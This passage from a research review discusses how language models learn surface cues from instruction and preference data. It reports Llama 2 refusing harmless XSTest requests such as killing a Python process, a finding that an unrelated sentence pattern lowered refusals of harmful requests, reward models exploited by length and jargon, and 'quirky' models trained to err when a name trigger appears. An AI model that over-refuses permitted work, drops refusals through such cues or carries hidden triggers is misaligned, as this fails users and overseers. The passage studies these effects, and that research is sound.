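This method would produce a drop even in a model with no grammatical habit. The "familiar" group contains only combinations that the model had already answered correctly, and a small change of wording usually doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. Some of the groups also look very small, since many of the scores are multiples of a sixth, an eighth or a ninth. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they couldn't confirm that those models had been trained on FlanV2. They didn't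 test reasoning models.

A safety case study found that adding a sentence pattern from an unrelated, harmless task could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Phrasing cues that nobody planted

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that this happens in ordinary training. The paper studies Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data, and traces odd behaviour back to particular groups of examples.

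Tülu 3 sometimes writes computer code when a prompt merely uses formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. The model also denies true statements about inventions. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he didn't. About 250 of its roughly 940,000 training examples correct questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" A model can therefore learn a phrasing cue from very few examples if nothing else in the data contradicts it.

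Murray and colleagues also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which usually call for one-word answers. The questions didn't ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, hardly changed on the same questions, so the new style probably wasn't just harder to read.

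Individual words can be cues too. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill a Python process", and 200 harmful requests for contrast, such as how to kill a person. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) fully refused 38% of the harmless requests. Asked about killing time at an airport, it responded first to the literal reading, refusing to suggest anything harmful, and then to the intended one, listing ways to pass the time. Röttger and colleagues suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful requests during training, but couldn't check because the data was private. Recent models have largely overcome this problem, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) describes the classic tests of this kind as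 close to saturated.

In *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) added a phrase that should change nothing, "without generating unrelated text", to instructions for three older models trained on FLAN templates. They varied the adjective and then replaced "text" with words typical of particular FLAN tasks. The largest model, FLAN-UL2, scored 53.1% on MMLU, an exam-style test, with the standard instruction. With the added phrase, it averaged 48.8% with the neutral word "text" and 33.3% with the task words. The smallest model lost only 1.3 points with the task words. Grading required an exact match, so some of the lost points may come from correct answers in the wrong format, though that would still be a change of behaviour caused by an irrelevant word.

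### How diverging items acquire their own phrasing

Diverging items are likely to enter a dataset as a separate group. Suppose the ordinary supervisors and the specialists in the earlier example of 1,000 items also wrote their own instructions. The ordinary supervisors wrote commands, such as "Round every figure in this table," and the specialists wrote questions, such as "Could you give these values as whole numbers?" Both mean the same thing, and neither group intended to leave a cue. But if all the questions belong to diverging items, a model can get every item right by departing from the wording whenever the request is a question.

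Surface cues can reveal whether an item's literal and intended readings differ even if the same people write every item. A writer might produce the items whose readings agree from an existing template and write the others by hand, because each of those needs its own story. Even if all the items used the same sentence patterns, their topics could still reveal the difference, for instance if only the items whose readings differ were medical.

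Nobody in these studies trained a model on instructions whose literal and intended readings differ, so how strongly a model would learn such cues is unknown. The results for Tülu 3 suggest that a few hundred similar items might be enough for a model to learn them, even in a very large training set.

To check for this, a researcher could adapt Shaib and colleagues' template swap by rewriting some of the specialists' items as commands and some of the ordinary supervisors' items as questions. A model that follows the intent should respond as before, while one that relies on phrasing will start rounding the hazard ratios and stop rounding the basketball scores. Before training the model, the researcher could also give a classifier only the parts of speech in each instruction. If the classifier can predict which items have different literal and intended readings, the grammar is a cue.

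### Do some training methods resist cues better?

The training method might also affect how easily a model picks up a cue. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
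- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

A misleading pattern was planted in either 10% or 90% of the training data, and each method was applied to three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Some patterns were irrelevant features of the good responses, such as a date. Others restricted the data to an unusually narrow range, for example by making every correct answer to a maths problem a number from 1 to 5.

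Three of the nine tasks involved instructions with strict constraints. Two paired a real constraint, either a maximum sentence length or a forbidden word, with a special word at the end of every sentence, so a model could use the special word as a proxy for correctness. In the third, correct responses used a vocabulary of only three words. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models, with the pattern in 10% and 90% of the data.

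| Task | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and special ending | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Forbidden word and special ending | 0.0% → 0.0% | 11.9% → 13.3% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

The first two tasks show almost nothing about the cue, because most models already failed completely at 10%. DPO's higher score on the second comes almost entirely from the smallest model, which got 34% right at the lower level, while the largest got 0.3%. On the third task, a stronger pattern lowered SFT's score by 5.6 points and DPO's by 3.0, but raised KTO's by 1.5. These differences are small, and without a version trained on clean data, it isn't possible to tell how much the 10% level had already lowered the scores.

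The damage was clearest in a task where models answered questions about a document. When the share of training data with "no answer" as the preferred response rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 10.8% for SFT, from 30.7% to 20.0% for KTO, and only from 30.9% to 28.4% for DPO. This took SFT from the most accurate of the three methods to the least accurate. An instruction dataset made up mostly of items whose literal and intended readings differ could similarly teach a model to depart from the wording too often, and SFT might be the most susceptible.

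No training method did best on every task. DPO and KTO did better on maths, and SFT did better on most of the document tasks. In several tasks, raising the level of the cue from 10% to 90% changed almost nothing. The models may still have learned the cue, since a model that has learned to add a pointless date can still give the right answer. Most of these cues were in the responses, as response length is in the training data for reward models. The cues that identify items where the literal and intended readings differ are in the prompt, so the ranking of methods might not carry over.

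### One requirement in several wordings

The wording of an instruction can affect a test score even if no cue distinguishes the items whose literal and intended readings differ. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an audit of eleven models in which the requirement stayed the same and only its wording changed. The models had to answer 100 short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and a program counted the words.

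| Wording | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

Negative wording doesn't explain the pattern, because the double negative in the first row did as well as the plain request. Length and word order both affect the score. In a further comparison with nine models, the plain request scored 54.9%, a longer positive version scored 48.2%, and a positive version with the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N") scored 36.7%.

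People don't find the wordings that models follow less often ambiguous. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but models complied with it 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain request.

The effect of the "avoid" wording varied with the requirement. It reduced compliance from 77.4% to 44.3% when models had to use a given keyword exactly once, but raised it from 13.1% to 20.6% when they had to produce strictly formatted JSON. The wording "Use no word count except N" also changed how models ranked. It reversed the order of 24.1% of the model pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.8 at the top.

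Zhan and colleagues didn't trace these effects to training data, so they can't say whether the models had learned cue rules or found some sentences harder to process. Either would distort a test of intent. If the diverging items state their main requirement after a long explanation and the agreeing items state it at the start, a model could score 18 points lower on the diverging items for that reason alone. The result would look the same as if the model had failed to see what the user wanted. Zhan and colleagues recommend testing several wordings and reporting the average, the worst result and any changes in ranking.

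### One input with two instructions

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, July 2026) used the opposite design, keeping the input fixed and changing the instruction. A model received the same multiple-choice question twice, once with an instruction to answer it correctly and once with an instruction to pick a wrong option. For sentiment, the second instruction was to give the opposite label, and for arithmetic it was to give twice the correct answer.

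Their main measure is how often a model gives the same answer when told not to, among the items it gets right under the normal instruction. The table shows this failure rate for Qwen3.5 models on one dataset of each kind.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Sentiment | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 95.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 89.8% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 29.5% | 19.9% |
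| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 2.7% | 17.7% |

The smallest models nearly always ignored the unusual instruction in the first two tasks, while the largest rarely did. The arithmetic column is less reliable because it counts a failure only when a model gives the original answer. A model that gives neither that answer nor its double isn't counted as failing.

Phrasing mattered here as well. Each instruction came in three versions. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57% across the versions with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have obeyed at least one version most of the time and mostly ignored another. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step thinking and took multiple-choice and sentiment answers directly from the probabilities for the first word or letter. A model therefore had to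 find the right answer and reverse it without writing out any steps, so the failure rates may be lower in normal use.

Because the input is identical each time, the model can't infer which answer the user wants from its topic, length or difficulty. But the unusual request is explicit in these instructions, so their literal and intended readings agree. When the model fails, it falls back on a habit when it should follow the wording, which is the reverse of rounding a hazard ratio. A test of intent would need to keep the instruction fixed and change the circumstances, as a minimal pair does.

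### Remedies tested and proposed

Murray and colleagues tested two changes to the training data to stop Tülu 3 from learning to deny true claims about inventions. Removing examples that corrected false claims reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding examples that confirmed true ones. Every version of the model still rejected over 90% of false claims, which is what the examples were meant to teach. The experiments didn't include the later reinforcement learning stages of training.

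Paraphrasing the training instructions also helped a model that controls a simulated robot. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), the model's success rate fell by 36.8 percentage points when a familiar instruction was reworded, but by only 4.0 points after training on varied wordings. For a control model with the same extra training but no paraphrases, it fell by 43.6 points. In a related experiment, the retrained model still almost never succeeded when given the wrong instruction, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring the words.

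Another method is to tell the model about the cue during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on reviews in which any mention of a restaurant's ambiance went with a high rating. Some of the training prompts included an instruction to rely on this pattern. When tested without that instruction on reviews with the pattern reversed, the model trained with the best prompt kept most of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost because of the cue. Prompts that named a different feature, such as food, worked much worse, so the method depends on developers having already found the cue.

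Changing the system prompt worked less well. Removing Llama 2's system prompt reduced its full refusals of XSTest's harmless requests from 38% to 14%. Adding a safety prompt to a Mistral model raised its refusals of harmful requests from 23.5% to 87.5%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 0.8% to 9.6%.

Other remedies are only proposals so far. Shaib and colleagues suggest more varied sentence patterns within each subject, but Zewe notes that they didn't test any fixes. Röttger and colleagues suggest training on contrasting examples, and Shuieh and colleagues suggest following SFT with a preference method.

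Paraphrasing would not remove a topic cue, because a paraphrased medical item is still medical. It would be better to use Murray and colleagues' balancing method and add medical items whose wording should be followed exactly.

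## Reward models trained on easy or short examples

Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores to train a language model. If the judged examples contain a surface cue, the reward model can learn it and pass it on to the language model. In an early test, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models on examples that people can judge and examined what the models had learned.

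### How a reward model scores responses

A reward model reads an instruction and a response and produces one number, which is higher for better responses. It learns from pairs of responses to the same instruction, each with a label for the better one. The difference between the two scores gives a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the model gives A an 82% chance of being better. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels as well as possible.

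For the rounding instruction, a good reward model would prefer the response that leaves hazard ratios unrounded in one table and the response that rounds basketball scores in another. But if supervisors can label only the tables they understand, the developer has to hope that the model also judges the others correctly.

### 69 shifts from one dataset to another

People can't directly check a reward model on tasks they can't judge, so Clymer and colleagues instead trained on one dataset and tested on a different one whose answers they knew. They built 69 of these pairs, which they call distribution shifts. ChatGPT wrote at least part of most of the datasets. A student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average.

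In an "extreme" shift, the test is very different from the training data but doesn't target any particular mistake. For example, a model might train on Python programming and be tested on US history, or train on easy questions and be tested on hard ones. A "probing" shift tests whether the model has learned a specific wrong rule, using items on which that rule and the right one disagree. The earlier collection of 1,000 instructions had no such items.

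The main model was LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in 2023. The researchers trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Accuracy compared with capability

A reward model trained in English might fail in Spanish because it learned the wrong rule or because it knows little Spanish. To separate these explanations, Clymer and colleagues also trained a model on examples from the test dataset and used its accuracy as the upper limit of the model's capability. They define "elicitation" as the model's test accuracy after the original training divided by this capability.

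They also compared each result with a baseline that needs no training and picks whichever response is more predictable under the language model. "Differential elicitation" is the improvement over this baseline divided by capability. For example, a model trained on programming scored 58.8% on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The baseline scored 40.7%, and capability was 93.9%. Elicitation was 58.8/93.9 = 63%, and differential elicitation was (58.8 − 40.7)/93.9 = 0.19.

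LLaMA-30B did well on the extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, it reached 87% elicitation on US history and 96% on problems in a made-up version of Python. Elicitation averaged 85% for extreme shifts but only 53% for probing ones. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

### Harder questions, longer answers and wrong answers

The table shows differential elicitation for five shifts. A score of zero means only that the model matched the baseline, which can be far below chance, so the last column gives the score for random guessing. Mass Mean Shift, the best of the seven methods tested, compares the model's internal activity on good and bad responses.

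| Training → test | LoRA | Mass Mean Shift | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy → hard general instructions | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Easy → hard programming | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Shorter response preferred → longer response preferred | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary instructions → requests for a wrong answer | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary instructions → offers of a reward for disobeying | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

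Reward models transferred fairly well from easy to hard items. Clymer and colleagues defined difficulty by how many English speakers could evaluate a task. After training on easy Raven's matrices, which are puzzles about patterns of shapes, LLaMA-30B scored 75% on hard ones. On programming, it did well above chance but worse than the untrained baseline.

These results don't show that the model learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. The easy and hard versions of a task can share the same cues, so a rule based on those cues that the model learned on one version may also work on the other. The researchers also suspected that training had taught the model a narrow method for solving the Raven puzzles.

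Later studies of language models in general have had mixed results. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted items from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that transfer weakened as the difficulty gap between training and test items grew. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy planning tasks improved results on hard ones for every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. These findings are compatible, since a model can improve on hard tasks and still do much worse on them than on easy ones.

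The length shift is closest to the problem with instructions. The better response was always the shorter one in the training set and always the longer one in the test. The figures in the table imply that LoRA's accuracy on the test was close to 0%, so the model had learned to pick the shorter response.

Clymer and colleagues then mixed some examples from the test dataset into the 650 training examples. For most shifts, adding about six changed the results completely. On the length shift, the model kept making the same mistake even when 10% of its training examples contradicted the rule. Its training loss still fell almost to zero, so the researchers suggest it may have memorised the exceptions. The same could happen with instructions if a dataset contains only a few hard-looking items that the model should take literally.

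The requests for wrong answers were science questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. In training, responses that followed the instruction had almost always been correct. The model kept preferring correct answers, so its accuracy was about 10% at best. A model trained on programming instead reached 42%, which was still below chance.

In the last row of the table, each prompt offered a reward for disobeying. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks, says not to answer in capitals, and offers $100 for using them. The researchers describe the model as preferring blatantly disobedient responses, but its average accuracy was almost exactly 50%. The offers seem to have made its choices unreliable rather than consistently disobedient.

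As in Farajidizaji and Raina's tests, these requests are explicit, so their literal and intended readings agree. Clymer and colleagues defined instruction following as avoiding egregious violations under any commonsense interpretation, which excludes most cases where the wording and the intent differ. The largest Qwen3.5 model rarely ignored requests for wrong answers in 2026, so the LLaMA-30B results don't reliably show how often current models ignore them.

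### Was predictability the cue?

The baseline relies on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is exp(−m), where m is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to each successive word or word fragment. A two-word response with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, while one with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, so the baseline would choose the first.

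Across the 69 shifts, the trained model tended to do well where the baseline did well (r = 0.7). It chose the less surprising response, as the baseline does, on 70% of the test items, slightly more often than it chose the response that followed the instruction (66%).

Perplexity would have been a useful cue in training. There are many ways to get an answer wrong and few to get it right, so good responses are often more predictable. In the training sets for the extreme shifts, picking the lower-perplexity response was right 78% of the time.

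Yet Clymer and colleagues doubted that the model had learned this rule. If it had, its mistakes should have matched the baseline's most closely when low perplexity had best predicted the right response in training, but that relationship was weak (r = 0.2). They also trained models on datasets where low perplexity usually pointed to the wrong response. If those models had learned to prefer surprising responses, their correlation with the baseline should have become negative, but it only disappeared. This test is less conclusive, because many of those datasets were narrow and had other obvious cues that a model could use instead.

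The researchers suggested that training on internet text may make some features, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, more noticeable to a model. A reward model might then favour those features, which also tend to make text predictable. The researchers had only weak evidence for this.

Later work makes it more plausible that earlier training influences reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical data, starting from two different language models. Those based on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The original language models differed in the same way. It took about 100,000 preference pairs to mostly remove this difference, whereas GENIES trained on only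 650 examples at a time. But the 2026 study used one-word answers about values, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens with instructions.

Predictability also affects models that judge answers. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), three language models checked solutions to maths problems, and each was more likely to call a solution wrong when the text was less predictable to that model.

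### Removing cues before measuring capability

Surface cues can also distort estimates of a model's capabilities. In the sycophancy tests, which check whether a model favours excessive agreement with the user, particular prompts always went with particular answers. A model trained on those items could score very well by learning which answer went with each prompt, without recognising sycophancy.

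Clymer and colleagues therefore made versions of the test data without these cues, called "target reference" datasets, and measured capability on them. Suppose a model scores 60% after its original training and could reach 75% without using cues. Its elicitation is 60/75 = 80%. If a cue raised the capability estimate to 100%, elicitation would appear to be 60%, and the training method would look worse than it was.

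The researchers still evaluated the reward models on the original test. This is reasonable because the models hadn't trained on its labels, so they couldn't have learned cues found only there. For most datasets, the reference version was identical to the original, so the cleaning removed only cues the researchers already knew about.

A laboratory could make the same mistake if it measured capability on instructions that all look hard and whose literal and intended readings differ. It might then blame its usual training for failing to bring out an ability the model never had.

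### The best of seven methods

The researchers selected 15 of the hardest shifts as a benchmark and tried seven ways of adapting LLaMA-30B. Three of these were putting examples in the prompt, training an addition to the prompt, and LoRA. The other four search for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good from bad responses. Mass Mean Shift, for example, subtracts the average activity for bad responses from the average for good ones, then checks which of two new responses lies further in that direction.

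Mass Mean Shift averaged 0.12 on differential elicitation, compared with 0.04 for LoRA and a rough ceiling of 0.48, but it stayed near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. More than half of its lead over LoRA came from the length shift, where LoRA was almost always wrong and Mass Mean Shift was right about 60% of the time. Avoiding the wrong rule on that shift raised Mass Mean Shift's average a great deal, although it had hardly learned the right rule.

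LoRA reached 94% accuracy on these tests when trained on examples from them. A high score on items like the training data was therefore a poor predictor of a method's accuracy after a distribution shift.

GENIES has two other limits, both of which the researchers said needed further work. Its reward models only choose between two finished responses. A language model trained against a reward model can learn to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so good average accuracy may not be enough. The second limit is that people can judge the tasks, so a model could pass by imitating human judgement, which wouldn't help where people are wrong.

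### Length and style in newer reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with reward models in three settings. In two settings, the improvement from training disappeared when they compared only responses of similar length. A reward based only on length did nearly as well as a learned reward model.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that reward models still respond to length and style, although some now prefer shorter responses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to add one feature at a time, such as extra length or technical jargon, and compared four reward models' choices with people's. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time. People also liked lists, so the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those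 pairs. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon and more than half of those that tested vague answers.

The jargon result matters for instructions because items whose literal and intended readings differ are often technical. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 response pairs from the models' training data. When only one response contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Models trained on that data favoured jargon much more often than people did in the controlled comparison. A slight imbalance in the labels may be enough to produce a strong preference, though the researchers didn't test this by retraining models without the imbalance.

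*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one on school maths. Each question had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. A model unaffected by length would prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. The older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several of the newer ones did worse, sometimes choosing a short wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

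The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". A response that departs from an instruction may well include a phrase like that, so a reward model could mark it down for its tone even if it does what the user wanted.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) tested five reward models on real votes from people comparing chatbots. It used 1,000 pairs in which the person preferred the shorter response, and the other response was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The reward models agreed with the person only 32.8% of the time on average, with individual scores from 20.3% to 50.7%.

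That figure probably overstates the bias. The test contains only pairs where the person preferred the shorter response, and some of those choices will reflect unusual tastes or carelessness. As with the flipped TruthfulQA pairs, a model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%.

A reward model can penalise padding in maths solutions and still favour long, heavily formatted answers in conversation. The maths and chatbot results are therefore compatible, even though both studies included models from the same recent family, Skywork-Reward-V2. One Skywork model that penalised long maths answers also tended to give longer responses higher scores on a broader benchmark, although some of those responses may have been better. A reward model that passes a length test in one subject could therefore still have a length bias in another.

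These biases can also affect models that write responses, an effect GENIES didn't test. Liu, Miao and colleagues used one of their reward models to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and its average response grew from 274 to 331 words. When they edited the reward model to depend less on features such as length and confidence, the average was 285 words, and an AI judge rated the responses slightly higher.

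### Penalising length and getting overconfidence

Correcting one cue can make a model rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (length in tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, the penalty subtracted 4 points from a response for every extra 100 tokens (words or word fragments). This made responses shorter, as intended, but it also made the model express too much confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred with λ = 0, so the penalty, rather than the rest of the training, caused both. Scores on a multiple-choice exam stayed about the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

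Something similar happened when McCoy and colleagues used an unbalanced set of passive sentences to correct a model's reliance on word overlap, and the model learned a wrong rule about passives instead. In both cases, the repair would have seemed to work if researchers had tested only for the original cue.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved to another feature. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select responses or train a model, then measuring several features of the resulting responses as well as their accuracy. For an instruction dataset balanced for length, this would mean checking whether the trained model now departs from the literal wording whenever a request contains technical terms.

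## Difficulty as a signal that models can read

Test builders can match diverging and agreeing items for length, vocabulary and phrasing, but the diverging items may still be harder to work out. Changing "2-by-3" to "8-by-8" in the question "How many ways are there to tile a 2-by-3 floor with dominoes?" barely alters the wording but raises the answer from 3 to 12,988,816. If a model can detect from its own processing that an item is hard, it can learn to depart from the wording on hard items, even if a person reading the dataset would see no pattern.

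Studies of models' internal activity suggest that they can tell, at least for mathematics and programming.

### What a linear probe measures

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the prompt from one of these lists:

predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

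Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit the known difficulty of some training prompts, then test the formula on other prompts. The language model doesn't change. The probe can only add up weighted numbers, so if it predicts difficulty well, the activations already contained difficulty, or something correlated with it, in a simple form.

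### Difficulty ratings recovered from 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 open models. They used a collection of problems in which each problem's difficulty is calculated from records of who solved it. The table shows the best result for each type of problem.

| Problems | Whose results set the difficulty | Best rank correlation |
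|---|---|---|
| AMC (American Mathematics Competitions) | People's | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | People's | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | Language models' | 0.58 |

Even a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.82 on the AMC problems. Models are much worse at estimating difficulty when asked to do it in words, so a test builder can't rule out this cue by asking the model which items look hard.

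Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. However, the two kinds of rating cover different problems, which weakens the comparison. GSM8K's problems are all at school level, and if they vary less in difficulty, they would be harder to rank whether humans or models rated them. The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers reported the best of many layers and token positions for each model.

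They then probed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, during reinforcement learning that raised its score on 500 maths problems from 64.7% to 76.2%. Probes for human difficulty worked as well as before or better, while probes for model-rated difficulty got up to 50% worse in some layers. This was a single training run, but it gives no reason to expect that human difficulty will become harder to read from a model as the model improves.

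### Is it difficulty or something simpler?

Harder competition problems may be longer or cover different topics, and Lugoloobi and Russell don't report how well those features alone predict the ratings. Later studies tested simpler explanations more directly.

*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate about 4,000 AMC problems into 20 other languages. The researchers trained a probe in one language and tested it on different problems in another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank correlation was 0.78 across languages, compared with 0.82 within one language. The probes therefore can't depend mainly on particular English words, but they could still use numbers, formulas and relative length, which translation mostly preserves.

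Transfer between languages worked best using layers about halfway through the network, while probes for a single language worked best using layers near the end. Using those late layers for transfer lowered the correlation by 0.18.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared probes with several simpler predictors. Their 1,040 planning problems covered eight tasks, such as listing the actions that are possible in a given situation. They estimated two kinds of difficulty for each problem from how often language models succeeded or failed. They then trained a probe on seven tasks and tested it on the eighth, repeating this with each task held out in turn. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) for two sizes of Qwen3.5.

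| Information used to predict difficulty | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Activations, after removing what simple features predict | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Simple features, such as plan length and number of actions | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Which task the problem belongs to | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Activations, with the difficulty ratings shuffled | 3.99 | 4.24 |

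The task-identity baseline is weaker than it looks. When the test task is missing from the training data, knowing its name doesn't help, so the baseline can do little more than guess an average. Holding out whole tasks is what prevents the probe from succeeding by recognising the task.

The comparison with simple features is more useful, and the activations predicted difficulty better than those features did for both models. But once Huang and colleagues removed everything the features could predict, the larger model's probe lost about two thirds of its advantage over the task-identity baseline, while the smaller model's lost hardly any. They also chose the best layer using the same held-out tasks, which makes the activations look somewhat better than they would on new tasks.

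A model can base a cue rule on difficulty itself or on features that accompany it. Which one it uses affects how test builders can fix the test, because they can match items for length and number of steps but not for features they haven't identified.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe shows that information is available in a model's activations, but not that the model relies on it when it responds. Huang and colleagues found this gap when they trained probes to judge whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' own verdicts were right only 50% of the time. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model's verdict was wrong.

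Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether a model uses the difficulty signal by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations while it writes. Steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy" improved its accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, shortened its responses and made it write more code. Steering it towards "hard" mostly lowered its accuracy. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a meaningless word fragment until it ran out of space, while the steered model solved the problem.

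That is weak evidence about difficulty in particular, because it comes from one small model and Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with pushes in random directions. Any push that stopped the repetition might have raised the score.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, did include such controls. They identified some attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that responded more to easy maths problems and others that responded more to hard ones, then strengthened one group and weakened the other. When they adjusted these heads in Qwen2.5-7B to make problems seem easier, a separate difficulty probe's estimates changed by 0.14 points, compared with 0.37 when they adjusted random heads. However, responses were 90 tokens shorter than with the random adjustment.

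Making problems seem harder lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's responses by 365 tokens compared with adjusting random heads. The same kind of change shortened the responses of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 101 tokens compared with adjusting other heads of similar strength. So something related to difficulty seems to influence how much a model writes, but the direction differed between these two models.

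These experiments make it likely that a cue rule could use difficulty as a signal, but they don't show how readily a model would learn such a rule. None of them tested whether a model follows the wording of an instruction.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied models deliberately trained to follow a wrong rule. They tested whether a probe could recover the right answer when the model gave a wrong one, including on questions harder than any used to train the probe.

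The researchers fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob believes that the first digit of every sum is one higher than it is, so the model should reject "12 + 34 = 56" for Alice and accept it for Bob. They used 12 datasets and eight base models, which made 96 quirky models. Each dataset also had a measure of difficulty.

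| Dataset | What Bob's answer depends on | What makes an item count as hard |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Whether the first digit is one too high | The smaller of the two numbers is large |
| Capital cities | Whether the city is the largest in its region | The city has a small population |
| Product reviews | Whether the review contains any of 2,000 positive words | Other language models find the answer hard to predict |
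| Inference (from SNLI) | Whether the hypothesis contains a negation | Other language models find the answer hard to predict |

Some of Bob's mistakes come from rules based on surface cues. The negation rule comes directly from the artifacts that Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI. A quirky inference model therefore answers correctly for Alice and follows a known surface cue for Bob.

### From Alice's easy items to Bob's hard ones

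The most demanding test used the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Alice's easy items, where the labels were correct, and applied it to Bob's hard items, where the model had learned to answer wrongly. If the probe had learned to recognise correct answers, it should still have identified them in Bob's items.

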